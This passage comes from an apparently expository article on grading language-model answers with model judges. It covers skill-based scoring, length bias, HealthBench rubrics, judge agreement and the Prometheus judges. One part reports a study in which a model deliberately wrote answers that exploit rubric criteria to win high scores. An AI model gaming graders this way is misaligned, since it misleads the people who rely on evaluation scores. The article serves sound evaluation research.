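| Conciseness | 0.296 | 0.507 |
| Readability | 0.089 | 0.223 |

People barely agreed on readability. The researchers attribute this to taste, which is probably part of the reason, but it may also be that nearly every answer was readable. In the full evaluation, the average readability scores of eight leading models all fell between 4.57 and 4.86, and raters can't agree much on differences that small. Whatever the cause, an overall score mixes this noise with the much more consistent judgments about correctness, whereas separate scores let a grader set the noise aside.

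The students agreed only moderately on factuality, even with a reference answer to consult. This is concerning because factuality is the skill that matters most for telling knowledge from confident wording. The reference covers the main point of a question, but an answer can contain many other claims that a rater has to check or take on trust.

### Making answers wordier

To test the effect of style directly, Ye and colleagues wrote more verbose versions of GPT-3.5's answers to the 89 hardest questions, a subset they named FLASK-Hard. GPT-4 scored the original and wordier versions at three levels of detail. The coarsest was one overall score, the middle level used the fixed skill rubrics, and the finest used up to five sub-questions for each question. GPT-4 had drafted these sub-questions and the researchers had pruned them. The next section covers this method.

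The scores were most consistent between the two versions at the finest level and least consistent when only a single overall score was given. The paper's text gives this order but not the size of the differences, so the benefit is hard to compare with the drop in flip rates that Tripathi and colleagues found when judges scored answers one at a time.

The test sensibly left out completeness and conciseness. Those scores should change when an answer gets wordier, since it becomes less concise and may become more complete. The result therefore covers only the ten skills for which length should be irrelevant. A total that includes completeness can still rise when an answer gets longer.

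A grader's scores can be consistent but wrong. Suppose an answer puts a battle in the wrong century, and GPT-4 misses the error and gives both the answer and a wordier version 5 for factuality. The consistency test counts this as a success. Testing the grader's accuracy also requires changes that should affect the score. *RubricRobustness*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, supplies some for benchmarks that use long lists of expert criteria. It takes answers that a judge has already scored and damages them by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. Ignoring harmless rewording while also marking down reversed facts is much harder for a judge than doing either alone.

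Ye and colleagues also calculated the correlation, across twelve models, between a model's average answer length and its score on each skill. It was 0.15 for logical correctness, 0.40 for factuality, 0.47 for readability, 0.74 for completeness, 0.76 for insightfulness and −0.73 for conciseness. They take the low figure for logical correctness as a sign that scoring skills separately reduces the bias towards length.

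That reading is plausible, but it rests on only twelve models, and four of them were different sizes of the same one, so they aren't fully independent. Even with twelve independent points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the correlations for completeness, insightfulness and conciseness are that strong. Completeness and conciseness correlate with length because their rubrics are partly about length, with top marks for completeness going to answers that provide "as much detail as possible". The correlation for insightfulness is more suspicious, since its rubric describes originality and doesn't mention length. Longer answers may have more original ideas because they have more room for them, or GPT-4 may mistake elaboration for insight, and the correlation can't show which.

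Other results suggest that style still affected some scores. For some skills, GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's way of writing to Bard's, while the human raters did not. Short answers may also have lowered a model's scores on skills unrelated to length. The researchers compared five LLaMA models tuned on different datasets. The one tuned on Flan V2, a collection of mostly brief answers, scored below the others on most skills. On questions with reference answers of fewer than five words, it did about as well as the others, and the gap shrank most for logical thinking and user alignment. A low logic score can therefore mean that a model writes too little for the judge to see its reasoning.

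### What the skill scores revealed about imitation models

The clearest benefit of separate scores was in comparing GPT-3.5 with models that had learned from its output. Vicuna is a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. WizardLM, of the same size, learned from 250,000 requests and answers that GPT-3.5 had helped to write. GPT-4 gave them these average scores:

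| Skill | Vicuna | WizardLM | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 4.65 | 4.72 | 4.86 |
| Conciseness | 4.36 | 4.45 | 4.56 |
| Factuality | 3.37 | 3.38 | 3.90 |
| Logical correctness | 2.57 | 2.70 | 3.77 |
| Logical robustness | 2.26 | 2.41 | 3.94 |

Vicuna trailed by 0.2 points on readability and by 1.7 on logical robustness. Gudibande and colleagues had found the same pattern by comparing crowd preferences with results on fixed-answer tests, but here it appeared within a single evaluation of mostly open-ended answers. Human raters' skill scores for Vicuna and Alpaca showed it too, so it was not just a quirk of GPT-4's scoring.

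In a family of open models from 7 to 65 billion parameters, the larger models were much better than the smallest at logical correctness, but no better at readability or harmlessness. A developer who measured only readability would have missed the improvement in logical correctness.

Scores for different skills diverged further on the hardest questions, a subset called FLASK-Hard. Logical correctness fell from 4.22 on the full set to 3.00 on the hard one for GPT-4, from 3.77 to 2.30 for GPT-3.5, and from 2.57 to 1.22 for Vicuna. GPT-4's readability score was 4.85 on the full set and 4.92 on the hard one. The hard questions include chess positions with a checkmate in one move and university-level theorems, and a model can present a wrong move as clearly as a right one. The researchers acknowledge that a few unusual answers can shift an average, since the subset has only 89 questions spread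 over twelve skills.

The results still depend on the judge. GPT-4 labelled the skills, wrote some of the reference answers, scored the models and gave itself the highest score on ten of the twelve skills. It was probably the strongest model compared, but its own scores are not independent evidence of that. When Claude replaced it as judge, Vicuna scored much closer to the proprietary models on logic and factuality. The human raters had seen a large gap, so the researchers kept GPT-4 as the judge. They suggested that Claude was too weak in those skills to grade them, in which case scoring logic separately from style does not help much.

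### Choosing skills and weights

Ye and colleagues report scores for twelve skills without combining them, so anyone who needs a ranking has to choose how much weight to give each skill. In their results, that choice can change which model comes first. With equal weight for all twelve skills, Claude averages 4.12 and GPT-3.5 averages 4.10. Doubling the weight of the three logic skills puts GPT-3.5 ahead, 4.07 to 4.05. Both leads are too small to mean much, but a leaderboard would still rank one model above the other.

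Averaging all the individual scores, instead of the twelve skill averages, still involves a choice of weights, because each skill counts in proportion to how often GPT-4 attached it to a question. Comprehension would count most, and harmlessness and metacognition least, simply because of the questions in the set. WizardLM's creators had reported that it beat GPT-3.5 on difficult questions, but on FLASK-Hard it scored 1.46 for logical correctness against GPT-3.5's 2.30. Ye and colleagues suggest that this discrepancy also came from the questions, because the two difficult sets required different skills.

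When scores are averaged, a high score in one skill can also offset a low score in another. Bard averages 3.86 over the twelve skills and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model averages 3.73, which makes them look similar. But Bard scored 0.88 points higher on logical robustness, and Llama scored 0.64 points higher on metacognition, which includes acknowledging gaps in its knowledge. Someone who wants help with programming would probably do better with Bard, and someone who wants cautious advice would probably do better with Llama.

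An average can also obscure changes within one model. StableVicuna, a variant of Vicuna that adds RLHF after supervised tuning, scored 2% to 4% higher than Vicuna on the three logic skills and lower on the other nine. Its average would have fallen despite the gains in logic.

The choice of skills can also bring back the reward for length. Across models, completeness and insightfulness scores rose with length and conciseness scores fell, so these effects partly cancel in a total. A grader who drops conciseness, perhaps because people disagree about it, but keeps the other two will tend to favour models that write more. A grader mainly interested in correctness could leave the style skills out of the total and report them separately. Another option is to set a minimum score for factuality and logical correctness, so that readability can't make up for a wrong answer. That minimum is only as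 reliable as the judge's factuality scores, and even people agreed only moderately on factuality.

It is worth checking that a profile's scores measure different things before relying on it. *Autorubric* (2026) notes that automated scoring with rubrics needs evidence of validity, including its internal consistency and how closely a judge's scores follow the rubric. If readability and factuality scores always rise and fall together, both may reflect a single general impression, even if the judge was instructed to keep them separate.

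### Finding the skills in the data

Ye and colleagues chose their twelve skills by adapting an earlier classification for reading and question answering. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) later derived skills from test results by applying factor analysis to many models' scores on many tasks. Factor analysis identifies groups of tasks on which the same models tend to do well or badly, and treats each group as a sign of one underlying skill. The analysis produced eight skills, including graduate-level reasoning, long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and precision, meaning exact agreement with reference outputs, numbers or factual details.

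Readability and conciseness are not on that list, but they may still be important, because factor analysis can only find skills that the tasks measure. Language models named the skills by summarising the tasks in each group. The paper presents eight as a balance between statistical support and ease of interpretation, not as the only correct number. A grader can therefore use four skills or twenty without contradicting any established result, though the choice is likely to affect what the profile shows.

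The labels can be more precise than FLASK's three skills per question. *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a set of long professional writing tasks graded with checklists, rates how much each checklist item requires each of eight general skills, such as gathering information from several places or condensing it. The ratings are not applicable, basic, intermediate and advanced. If a model fails mostly on items that require advanced condensing, a developer can see that it may be weak at condensing, which neither the overall score nor a list of failed items would show directly.

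In *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and Akhtar, 2026), a language model identifies the skills that benchmark questions need, and a cognitive diagnosis model then estimates how strong each AI model is in each skill. Education researchers developed cognitive diagnosis models, which are statistical, to work out which skills a student has mastered from their pattern of right and wrong answers. If a student solves fraction problems and word problems but fails those that combine fractions with geometry, the student is probably weak in geometry.

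Arda and colleagues found that the resulting profiles predicted models' performance on unseen questions more accurately than average scores did. Predictive accuracy is a stronger test of a set of skills than whether people find the labels acceptable, because badly chosen skills should produce profiles that predict poorly. Taking the results from an answer key leaves little room for a model's style to affect its profile, but limits the method to questions that have one.

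## Write criteria for each question

A judge using a reusable rubric for factuality has to know the facts to find errors. A question-specific rubric supplies those facts by listing what an answer to one question should and shouldn't say, and the judge decides whether each item applies. By writing this list, someone who knows the subject does the hardest part of the grading in advance. Ye and colleagues' sub-questions for FLASK-Hard were a simple version of this.

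A list of criteria can still reward style. Most criteria give points for including something, and a long, well-organised answer includes more than a short one, even if its main claim is false. How much a question-specific rubric favours correctness depends largely on how its criteria are worded and what it deducts points for.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

The best-known example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Each ends with a message for the assistant to answer. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and each criterion is worth a nonzero number of points from −10 to +10.

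*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of the rubric for a question from a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone and who wants to fix their posture. An answer earns 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for advising less texting and more calls. It loses 5 points if it doesn't advise seeking professional help for worsening symptoms such as tingling or weakness.

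The judge sees the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the criterion is met. The score for the answer is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the criterion is met and 0 if it is not. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the answer has the fault. The denominator counts only positive points, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a bad one can score less than 0.

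*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient who is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The paper shows four criteria: +10 for saying to call for help in the first two sentences, −10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help, +7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and +8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. The assistant recommended fluids and more clotting factor, but gave no dose and didn't say to call for help. On these criteria it gets −3 of a possible 25 points, a score of −0.12.

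A model's overall score is its average score across all conversations, and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that every conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes limiting this average to between 0 and 1, whereas Ravichandran and colleagues' code limits each answer's score before averaging. If one answer scores −0.5 and another 0.7, the average is 0.10, but raising the negative score to 0 first makes it 0.35. Limiting each answer's score hides how bad the worst answers are, and scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

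### A plain correct answer and a polished wrong one

Much can depend on one deduction, as this invented example shows. A user asks whether cooked rice that sat on the counter overnight is safe to eat after reheating. It isn't, because bacteria that grow in the rice can leave a toxin that survives heating.

The plain answer is "No, throw it away. Reheating won't make it safe." The polished answer has headings and a confident tone. It explains that bacteria multiply in warm rice, says that thorough reheating solves the problem, and advises refrigerating leftovers promptly.

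| Criterion | Points | Plain answer | Polished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says not to eat the rice | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Explains that bacteria can multiply in cooked rice at room temperature | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Says to refrigerate cooked rice promptly | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Says that reheating makes the rice safe | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Total, out of 12 | | 5 | −1 |
| **Score** | | **0.42** | **−0.08** |
| **Score without the deduction** | | **0.42** | **0.58** |

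The plain answer wins easily with the deduction, but without it the polished answer wins, even though its advice could make someone ill. The two criteria that the polished answer meets are both true and useful, and the judge has marked each correctly.

The three positive criteria are presence-based, meaning an answer meets them by including something, while the fourth is about avoiding an error. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria as presence-based and 22.5% as absence-based. For the 79 conversations that Hisada and colleagues adapted for Japan, 43% of the criteria concern completeness, 29% accuracy and only 7% communication quality. Such a rubric gives little direct credit for polish but a lot for including more information.

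Negative points sometimes penalise omissions rather than errors. In both the neck-pain and haemophilia examples, an answer loses points for leaving something out, so saying more avoids the deduction. Rubric authors who want to offset the advantage of long answers need to deduct points for false statements.

Giving the correct conclusion more weight can also work. If the first criterion were worth 8 points, the plain answer would win 0.53 to 0.47 without a deduction. But the extra weight wouldn't penalize an answer that reaches the right conclusion and then adds a dangerous tip, and the deduction penalizes only the error its author foresaw.

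That limit is serious in practice. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted clinical errors into answers, many of which clinicians judged capable of changing a diagnosis or treatment, and checked whether medical rubrics detected them. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the rubrics missed most often. More specific criteria helped because they gave the judge concrete facts to check, but they couldn't cover every possible error. Looking up outside evidence caught some of the missed errors, but it also flagged some of the original answers, which makes that result harder to interpret.

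### Wording a criterion

Whoever writes the criteria should know the subject well enough to recognise a plausible wrong answer. *PRBench* (2025) relies on finance and law professionals to write its criteria. It requires each criterion to cover exactly one aspect of an answer and to be objective enough that most readers would agree whether an answer meets it.

HealthBench doesn't always follow the first rule. Its neck-pain criterion combines relieving symptoms with improving posture, so an answer that only covers posture must get all 9 points or none. Two criteria worth 5 and 4 points would allow partial credit. But splitting can go too far and count the same thing twice. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which classifies faults in medical rubrics, warns against such redundant criteria. In the haemophilia example, an answer that omits the call for help misses out on 10 points and has another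 10 deducted. That may be reasonable in an emergency, but the rubric's author should intend it.

A criterion should state the claim an answer has to make, because one that only names a topic is too easy to satisfy. Both rice answers would meet "discusses reheating", but only the correct one would meet "says that reheating does not make the rice safe". An answer that advises against fluid resuscitation could meet a criterion that only requires mentioning fluid resuscitation. The criterion should also include any fact the judge needs. "Says to refrigerate the rice within two hours" is better than "gives the correct storage time", which requires the judge to supply the time. *PanCanBench* (2026), a set of questions about pancreatic cancer, asks the people writing criteria to make each one a complete sentence that makes sense on its own.

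Specific criteria have to fit the user's circumstances. One chest-pain conversation in HealthBench comes from Brazil, and its rubric gives 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. Hisada and colleagues first translated the conversation and rubric into Japanese without adapting them. None of the 54 answers from 18 models met that criterion, but 48 of the same answers met it after physicians changed the number to Japan's 119. The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department but didn't give the number. Before the judge sees any answers, the rubric's author has to make a medical judgment about whether such answers should lose all 9 points.

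Vague wording causes the opposite problem. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. A judge using it may give a high score to a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics.

The researchers also measured how easily a model could exploit a rubric. One model wrote answers intended to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. DeepSeek-V3 scored them from 0 to 10, and a third model, which didn't see the scores, decided whether each high-scoring answer was an exploit. With *PReMISE*'s initial rubrics, 46.4% of the attempts scored at least 7 and were confirmed as exploits. The researchers then had a model revise the criteria, for example by stating what not to reward or capping the score when an answer had a certain fault. The rate fell to 36.0%,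 while agreement between judges barely changed. In the rice example, a similar revision would withhold the points for "says not to eat the rice" if the answer also says that reheating makes it safe.

The improvement is useful, but more than a third of the attempts still succeeded. The original *PReMISE* criteria were also easier to exploit than two other sets, which had exploit rates of about 30% and 33%. Roy and colleagues suggest that the detail in the *PReMISE* criteria gave the attacking model a more precise target. Precise wording therefore also needs explicit exclusions. The exact rates may not carry over to criteria for a single question, because these results come from reusable rubrics and human reviewers agreed with only about 73% of the exploits that the third model identified.

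### Setting deductions and weights

*PRBench* uses negative criteria for irrelevant content as well as errors. One example deducts points for discussing a section of the US tax code unrelated to the question. Criteria like this discourage padding without penalising length itself. *PanCanBench* allows deductions of up to 10 points for incorrect, misleading or undesirable content. It also gives rubric authors several AI-written answers to each question so they can test their criteria before using them, which is a good way to find plausible errors.

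Negative criteria are easy to get backwards. Physicians working with Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench rubric that deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and another that both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for the same advice to stop a medicine. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics and were unrelated to translation or Japan. It is safer to deduct points for a specific false claim, such as "says that reheating makes the rice safe", than for "does not say that reheating is unsafe", which penalises an answer for leaving something out.

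It helps to decide which criteria are essential before assigning weights. *GAPS* (2025), a clinical benchmark with model-written rubrics, sorts positive criteria into those an answer must meet, should meet, and would benefit from meeting, with separate tiers for safety penalties. *PRBench* reserves 4 to 7 points for criteria that meaningfully strengthen an answer.

An author can then check the weights against sample answers. In the rice example, any deduction of more than 2 points keeps the plain answer ahead. A larger deduction makes each dangerous answer lower the model's average more, but many good answers can still outweigh a few dangerous ones. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) records critical failures separately for this reason.

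The plain answer is completely correct but scores only 0.42 because it is short. As with skill scores, the grader could report the criteria on bacteria and storage separately.

The grader also needs a rule for when the judge can't decide. *Autorubric*, an open-source program for grading with rubrics, lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. By default in its tests, the program skips that criterion and removes its points from the total. If a judge couldn't assess the plain answer on the 4-point criterion about bacteria, the score would rise from 5/12 (0.42) to 5/8 (0.63). Skipping the criterion makes sense if the judge lacks the necessary information, but it could reward an unclear answer. *Autorubric* can also score such a criterion as zero or as a failure. If a rubric has only deductions, the program starts the score at 1 and subtracts from it.

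### Do judges apply the criteria as physicians do?

Researchers check a judge by comparing its verdicts on individual criteria with those of experts. Simple accuracy can be misleading. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria in HealthBench's test of agreement as met, so a judge that always replied "met" would be right 77% of the time.

The usual measure is therefore macro F1, which *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) defines as the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". For each verdict,

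$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of times that the judge correctly gave that verdict, $FP$ the number of times it gave the verdict wrongly, and $FN$ the number of times it should have given the verdict but didn't. The judge that always replies "met" gets 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", for a macro F1 of about 0.44.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 0.709 on HealthBench. The model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (55% to 75% in both cases). However, this test used 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, so it gives less direct evidence about the criteria that physicians wrote for one conversation.

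Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs of an answer and a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between criteria explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, so rewriting the criteria would probably resolve only a small part of it. Conversations with missing context or ambiguous phrasing had more than twice the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Adding missing details to a question may therefore help more than rewriting its criteria, although missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation.

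Newer judges do better. Hisada and colleagues compared the verdicts of nine judge configurations with verdicts that physicians had settled by reviewing their disagreements. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.851 on a measure similar to macro F1, and the lowest scored 0.795. Two physicians working independently scored 0.756 against each other. Settled verdicts remove some of the individual quirks that make two physicians disagree, so the judges' higher scores don't make them better doctors. But the scores suggest that a current judge can apply clear criteria about as reliably as a single physician.

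Results outside medicine are more mixed. *Autorubric* had Gemini 3 Flash grade students' chemistry answers, and its verdicts matched the human graders' on 78.0% of the criteria. Showing it five graded examples raised this to 80.7%. In a test of three AI research tools with 931 criteria, two judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts and ranked the tools in the same order, but the top tool's lead over the second was statistically significant with only one judge. The judges disagreed on about 28% of criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about lists or depth, which are easier to check.

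### All criteria at once or one at a time

The HealthBench conversations that Hisada and colleagues adapted have about 13 criteria each on average. Grading 13 criteria separately means sending the same question and answer to the judge 13 times. *Autorubric* grades criteria separately by default so that one verdict is less likely to influence the next. Putting all the criteria in one prompt is much cheaper.

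Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared the two approaches at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. One dataset had 48 answers to specialised biology questions, with between 1 and 22 criteria each. The other had 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. In the one-at-a-time version, the judge gave each criterion 0 or 1 and the researchers added up the results. The table shows the average distance from the experts' scores as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better:

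| Judge | Biology, all at once | Biology, one at a time | DNA orders, all at once | DNA orders, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |

On the biology questions, the three smaller judges did better with one criterion per prompt, and the two larger ones did better with all the criteria in one prompt. The difference was large only for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the DNA orders, every judge did better with a single prompt, but the margins of error overlap. Dev and colleagues recommend a single prompt by default and suggest trying separate prompts for small judges or long lists of criteria.

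That is sensible advice on cost, but the study measured agreement with experts and did not test whether polish affects one approach more than the other. Its judges are also much less capable than current models, and it did not include reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

The study shows more clearly that splitting a rubric automatically can make grading less accurate. More criteria don't help if together they no longer measure what the experts were measuring. OpenAI's o4-mini broke general rubrics into smaller criteria, and an algorithm then set their weights using artificial examples. When GPT-4.1 graded how far AI models had complied with harmful requests, its error rose from 9.8% with the original rubric to 23.5% with the split one. With student essays, the error was almost unchanged for GPT-4.1 and rose for the other four judges.

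### Does splitting help by itself?

Studies of splitting answers into claims often change the prompt in other ways too, such as giving the judge more detailed instructions. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, kept the prompts similarly detailed. Each judge was given a question, a reference answer and a submitted answer, and decided whether the reference supported the submission fully, partly or not at all. The holistic judge used an overall rubric without listing claims. A second judge split the submission into claims and checked each against the reference. A third split the reference into claims and checked whether the submission covered each one.

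On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several valid answers, half of the submissions were complete and half covered only part of the reference. The judges' accuracy was:

| Judge | Holistic rubric | Split the submission | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% |

Splitting the submission made the judges less accurate than not splitting at all. A judge can confirm every claim in an answer and still miss what the answer left out. Splitting the reference gives the judge a list of what to look for, much as a question-specific rubric does. It used only 28% to 29% more tokens than the holistic version.

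When the wrong answers contained common misconceptions, however, splitting the submission was 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the holistic rubric. The difference was statistically significant for only two of four judges. Splitting therefore helps when the list matches the kind of fault the grader wants to find. A list of required points reveals omissions, and a list of the answer's own claims can reveal contradictions.

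The gain from splitting the reference also depends on treating every omission as a fault. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers, counting nine incomplete but correct ones as fully supported, splitting the reference became the least accurate of the three methods for every judge, though only by a few answers. Zhang also labelled a set of newly generated answers as complete. Judges using the split reference marked no more than 38% of these as complete, though some probably did omit something. A rubric copied from a long reference answer can penalise a short correct answer in the same way.

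Zhang also added a sentence of filler to 50 ASQA answers. This changed between 2% and 6% of verdicts when the judge split the submission, and between 4% and 10% when it used the holistic rubric. The difference is at most a few answers, so it is weak evidence that splitting reduces the effect of style.

### Criteria written by models

Writing 13 criteria for every question takes a lot of work, but models can do much of the drafting. Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 adapt HealthBench's criteria for Japan using Japanese sources. Specialist physicians accepted its version of 81% of the criteria and rewrote only 4% from scratch. But the model mostly added conditions and detail, and physicians had to change the weights, split compound criteria and remove redundant or clinically inappropriate ones. The model also started from physicians' rubrics, which is easier than writing criteria for a new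 question.

A model given only the question may add criteria that sound reasonable but have little to do with answering it. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is Canberra. The rubric has one criterion for the correct answer and two for style, all weighted equally. A wrong answer that meets both style criteria scores 2/3, while a plain "Canberra" scores 1/3.

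Their method tests each proposed criterion before adding it to the rubric. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a model proposes the criterion "check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps". The first test has two stages:

1. A model writes an answer that meets the new criterion and all the existing ones.
2. It edits that answer as little as possible so that it no longer meets the new criterion.

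Another model then compares the two versions. Here the edit leaves only "Answer: (C)", so the original wins and the criterion looks useful. This is misleading because the edit removed the whole explanation, not just the second step.

In the second test, a model first writes the best answer it can without meeting the new criterion. For example, the answer might explain that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. The model then edits the answer to meet the criterion, in this case by adding a second step. If the edited version is no better, the criterion is unnecessary. The method keeps a criterion only if the version that meets it wins both tests.

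Yang and colleagues used the resulting rubrics to choose the better answer in nine sets of answer pairs. Average accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 71.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Without the second test, accuracy fell to 76.1%. They also showed that reading a rubric isn't enough to judge it. After they added a plausible but harmful criterion to HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better rubric 40% of the time when it saw only the text, and 91% of the time when it saw answers written to satisfy each version.

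The method still relies on a model's overall preference between two answers. If that model tends to prefer answers with headings, a criterion that requires headings could pass both tests. The screening can therefore remove some style criteria but may keep those that match the model's preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can also fail when the model can't verify an answer, as with complex code. On one of the two sets of programming questions, accuracy rose only from 67.1% to 68.5%.

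## Choose or train the judge

Most of the experiments so far used a commercial model such as GPT-4 as the judge. A grader who does this pays for every verdict and depends on a company that can change the model without notice. The alternative is to train a smaller open model to grade and then keep it unchanged. Training may also make the judge reward style less, because the grader can choose examples in which style doesn't predict the score.

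Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, trained a judge to follow any rubric a user supplies, such as one for whether a message is formal enough to send to one's boss. Researchers have since reused their data for later judges.

### Teaching a model to follow any rubric

GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the training data, which the researchers named the Feedback Collection. They built it in four steps:

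1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics, each with one criterion and a description of every score from 1 to 5.
2. They repeatedly showed GPT-4 four of these rubrics and asked it for a new one, then had it paraphrase the results. This gave them 1,000 rubrics.
3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that would test the criterion, each with a reference answer worth a 5. This made 20,000 instructions.
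4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five more answers, one for each score, with feedback to justify the score. This made 100,000 graded answers.

In the last step, the researchers gave GPT-4 a score and had it write an answer that matched, which let them control the data closely. Each score has 20,000 answers, so a judge can't do well by favouring one score. The researchers also told GPT-4 to match the reference answer's number of sentences, and most answers were around 200 tokens long whatever their score. A model trained on ordinary ratings can learn that longer answers score higher, but in this data length barely predicts the score. The prompts set no similar limit on tone or formatting.

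Kim and colleagues then trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model. The resulting models, called Prometheus, take an instruction, the answer to grade, a rubric and a reference answer, and produce written feedback followed by a whole number from 1 to 5. One test instruction was to explain photosynthesis so that a middle-school student could understand it, and the rubric's criterion was whether a non-expert could follow the answer. The answer contained chemical formulas and words such as "chloroplasts". Prometheus's feedback identified the unexplained terms, and its score was 3, the same as GPT-4's.

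Crowd workers also scored 45 answers, each with a different rubric. The Pearson correlation with their scores was 0.897 for Prometheus, 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. With only 45 answers, the difference between Prometheus and GPT-4 is too small to show that either is better, but both were clearly better than GPT-3.5. The researchers had left out mathematics and coding, where they acknowledge GPT-4 was hard to beat.

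To see what each part of the data contributed, they trained versions of the smaller judge with one part missing. The first column below uses new rubrics and answers that GPT-4 made in the same way as the training data. The second uses Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from real assistants. Both show correlations with GPT-4's scores:

| Training data | New GPT-4-written answers | Real assistants' answers |
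|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without rubrics | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without written feedback | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without reference answers | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answers hurt performance most in both columns, though on real answers removing the rubrics hurt almost as much. The variety of rubrics mattered too. The researchers trained another 13-billion-parameter judge on only FLASK's twelve skill rubrics. On new rubrics its correlation was 0.454, barely above the untrained model's 0.450, while Prometheus reached 0.860. On FLASK's questions, the twelve-rubric judge did better than Prometheus, with 0.517 against 0.467. Someone who will only ever use one set of rubrics may therefore get a better judge by training it on that set.

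### Agreement with the model that wrote the data

GPT-4 wrote the answers, feedback and scores that Prometheus was trained on, so some of Prometheus's agreement with GPT-4 comes from that training. On new rubrics, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.860 with the intended scores, compared with 0.743 for GPT-4 when it graded the same answers without being given the intended scores. Prometheus had probably learned what GPT-4 tends to write when asked for an answer that deserves a particular score, such as 3, rather than become the better grader.

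Agreement was much weaker on answers from real assistants, whose mistakes weren't deliberately produced. Prometheus's scores correlated with GPT-4's at 0.466 on Vicuna Bench and 0.473 on MT-Bench, whereas GPT-4's repeated gradings correlated with each other at 0.925 and 0.952.

Two of the published examples suggest what Prometheus was missing. In one, an assistant wrote a C++ program to count how often a word appears in a file. The program overwrites the target word with each word it reads, so it compares each word with itself and counts every word in the file. GPT-4 found the bug and gave the program a 3, while Prometheus gave it a 5 and praised its documentation and error handling.

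The other example is a puzzle in which a man faces a pole just after sunrise and the pole's shadow falls to his right. The shadow points west, so he is facing south. The assistant had answered east. GPT-4's feedback included the correct direction and a score of 3, while Prometheus's feedback included the wrong direction, west, and a score of 1. Annotators marked GPT-4's feedback down for being too abstract. Across the whole test, they preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. But this is also an overall preference, and annotators can evidently prefer specific, forceful criticism even when it is wrong.

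Kim and colleagues also checked whether Prometheus gave longer answers higher scores and found no such trend. They did not include deliberately padded answers, so the check was not demanding.

### Merging a scoring judge with a comparing judge

Prometheus was trained only to score single answers. For *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) wanted one judge that could also compare two answers on a given criterion. Each instruction in the Feedback Collection has five graded answers, which make ten pairs, so they already had 200,000 comparisons with a known winner. They had GPT-4 write new feedback on how the answers in each pair differed.

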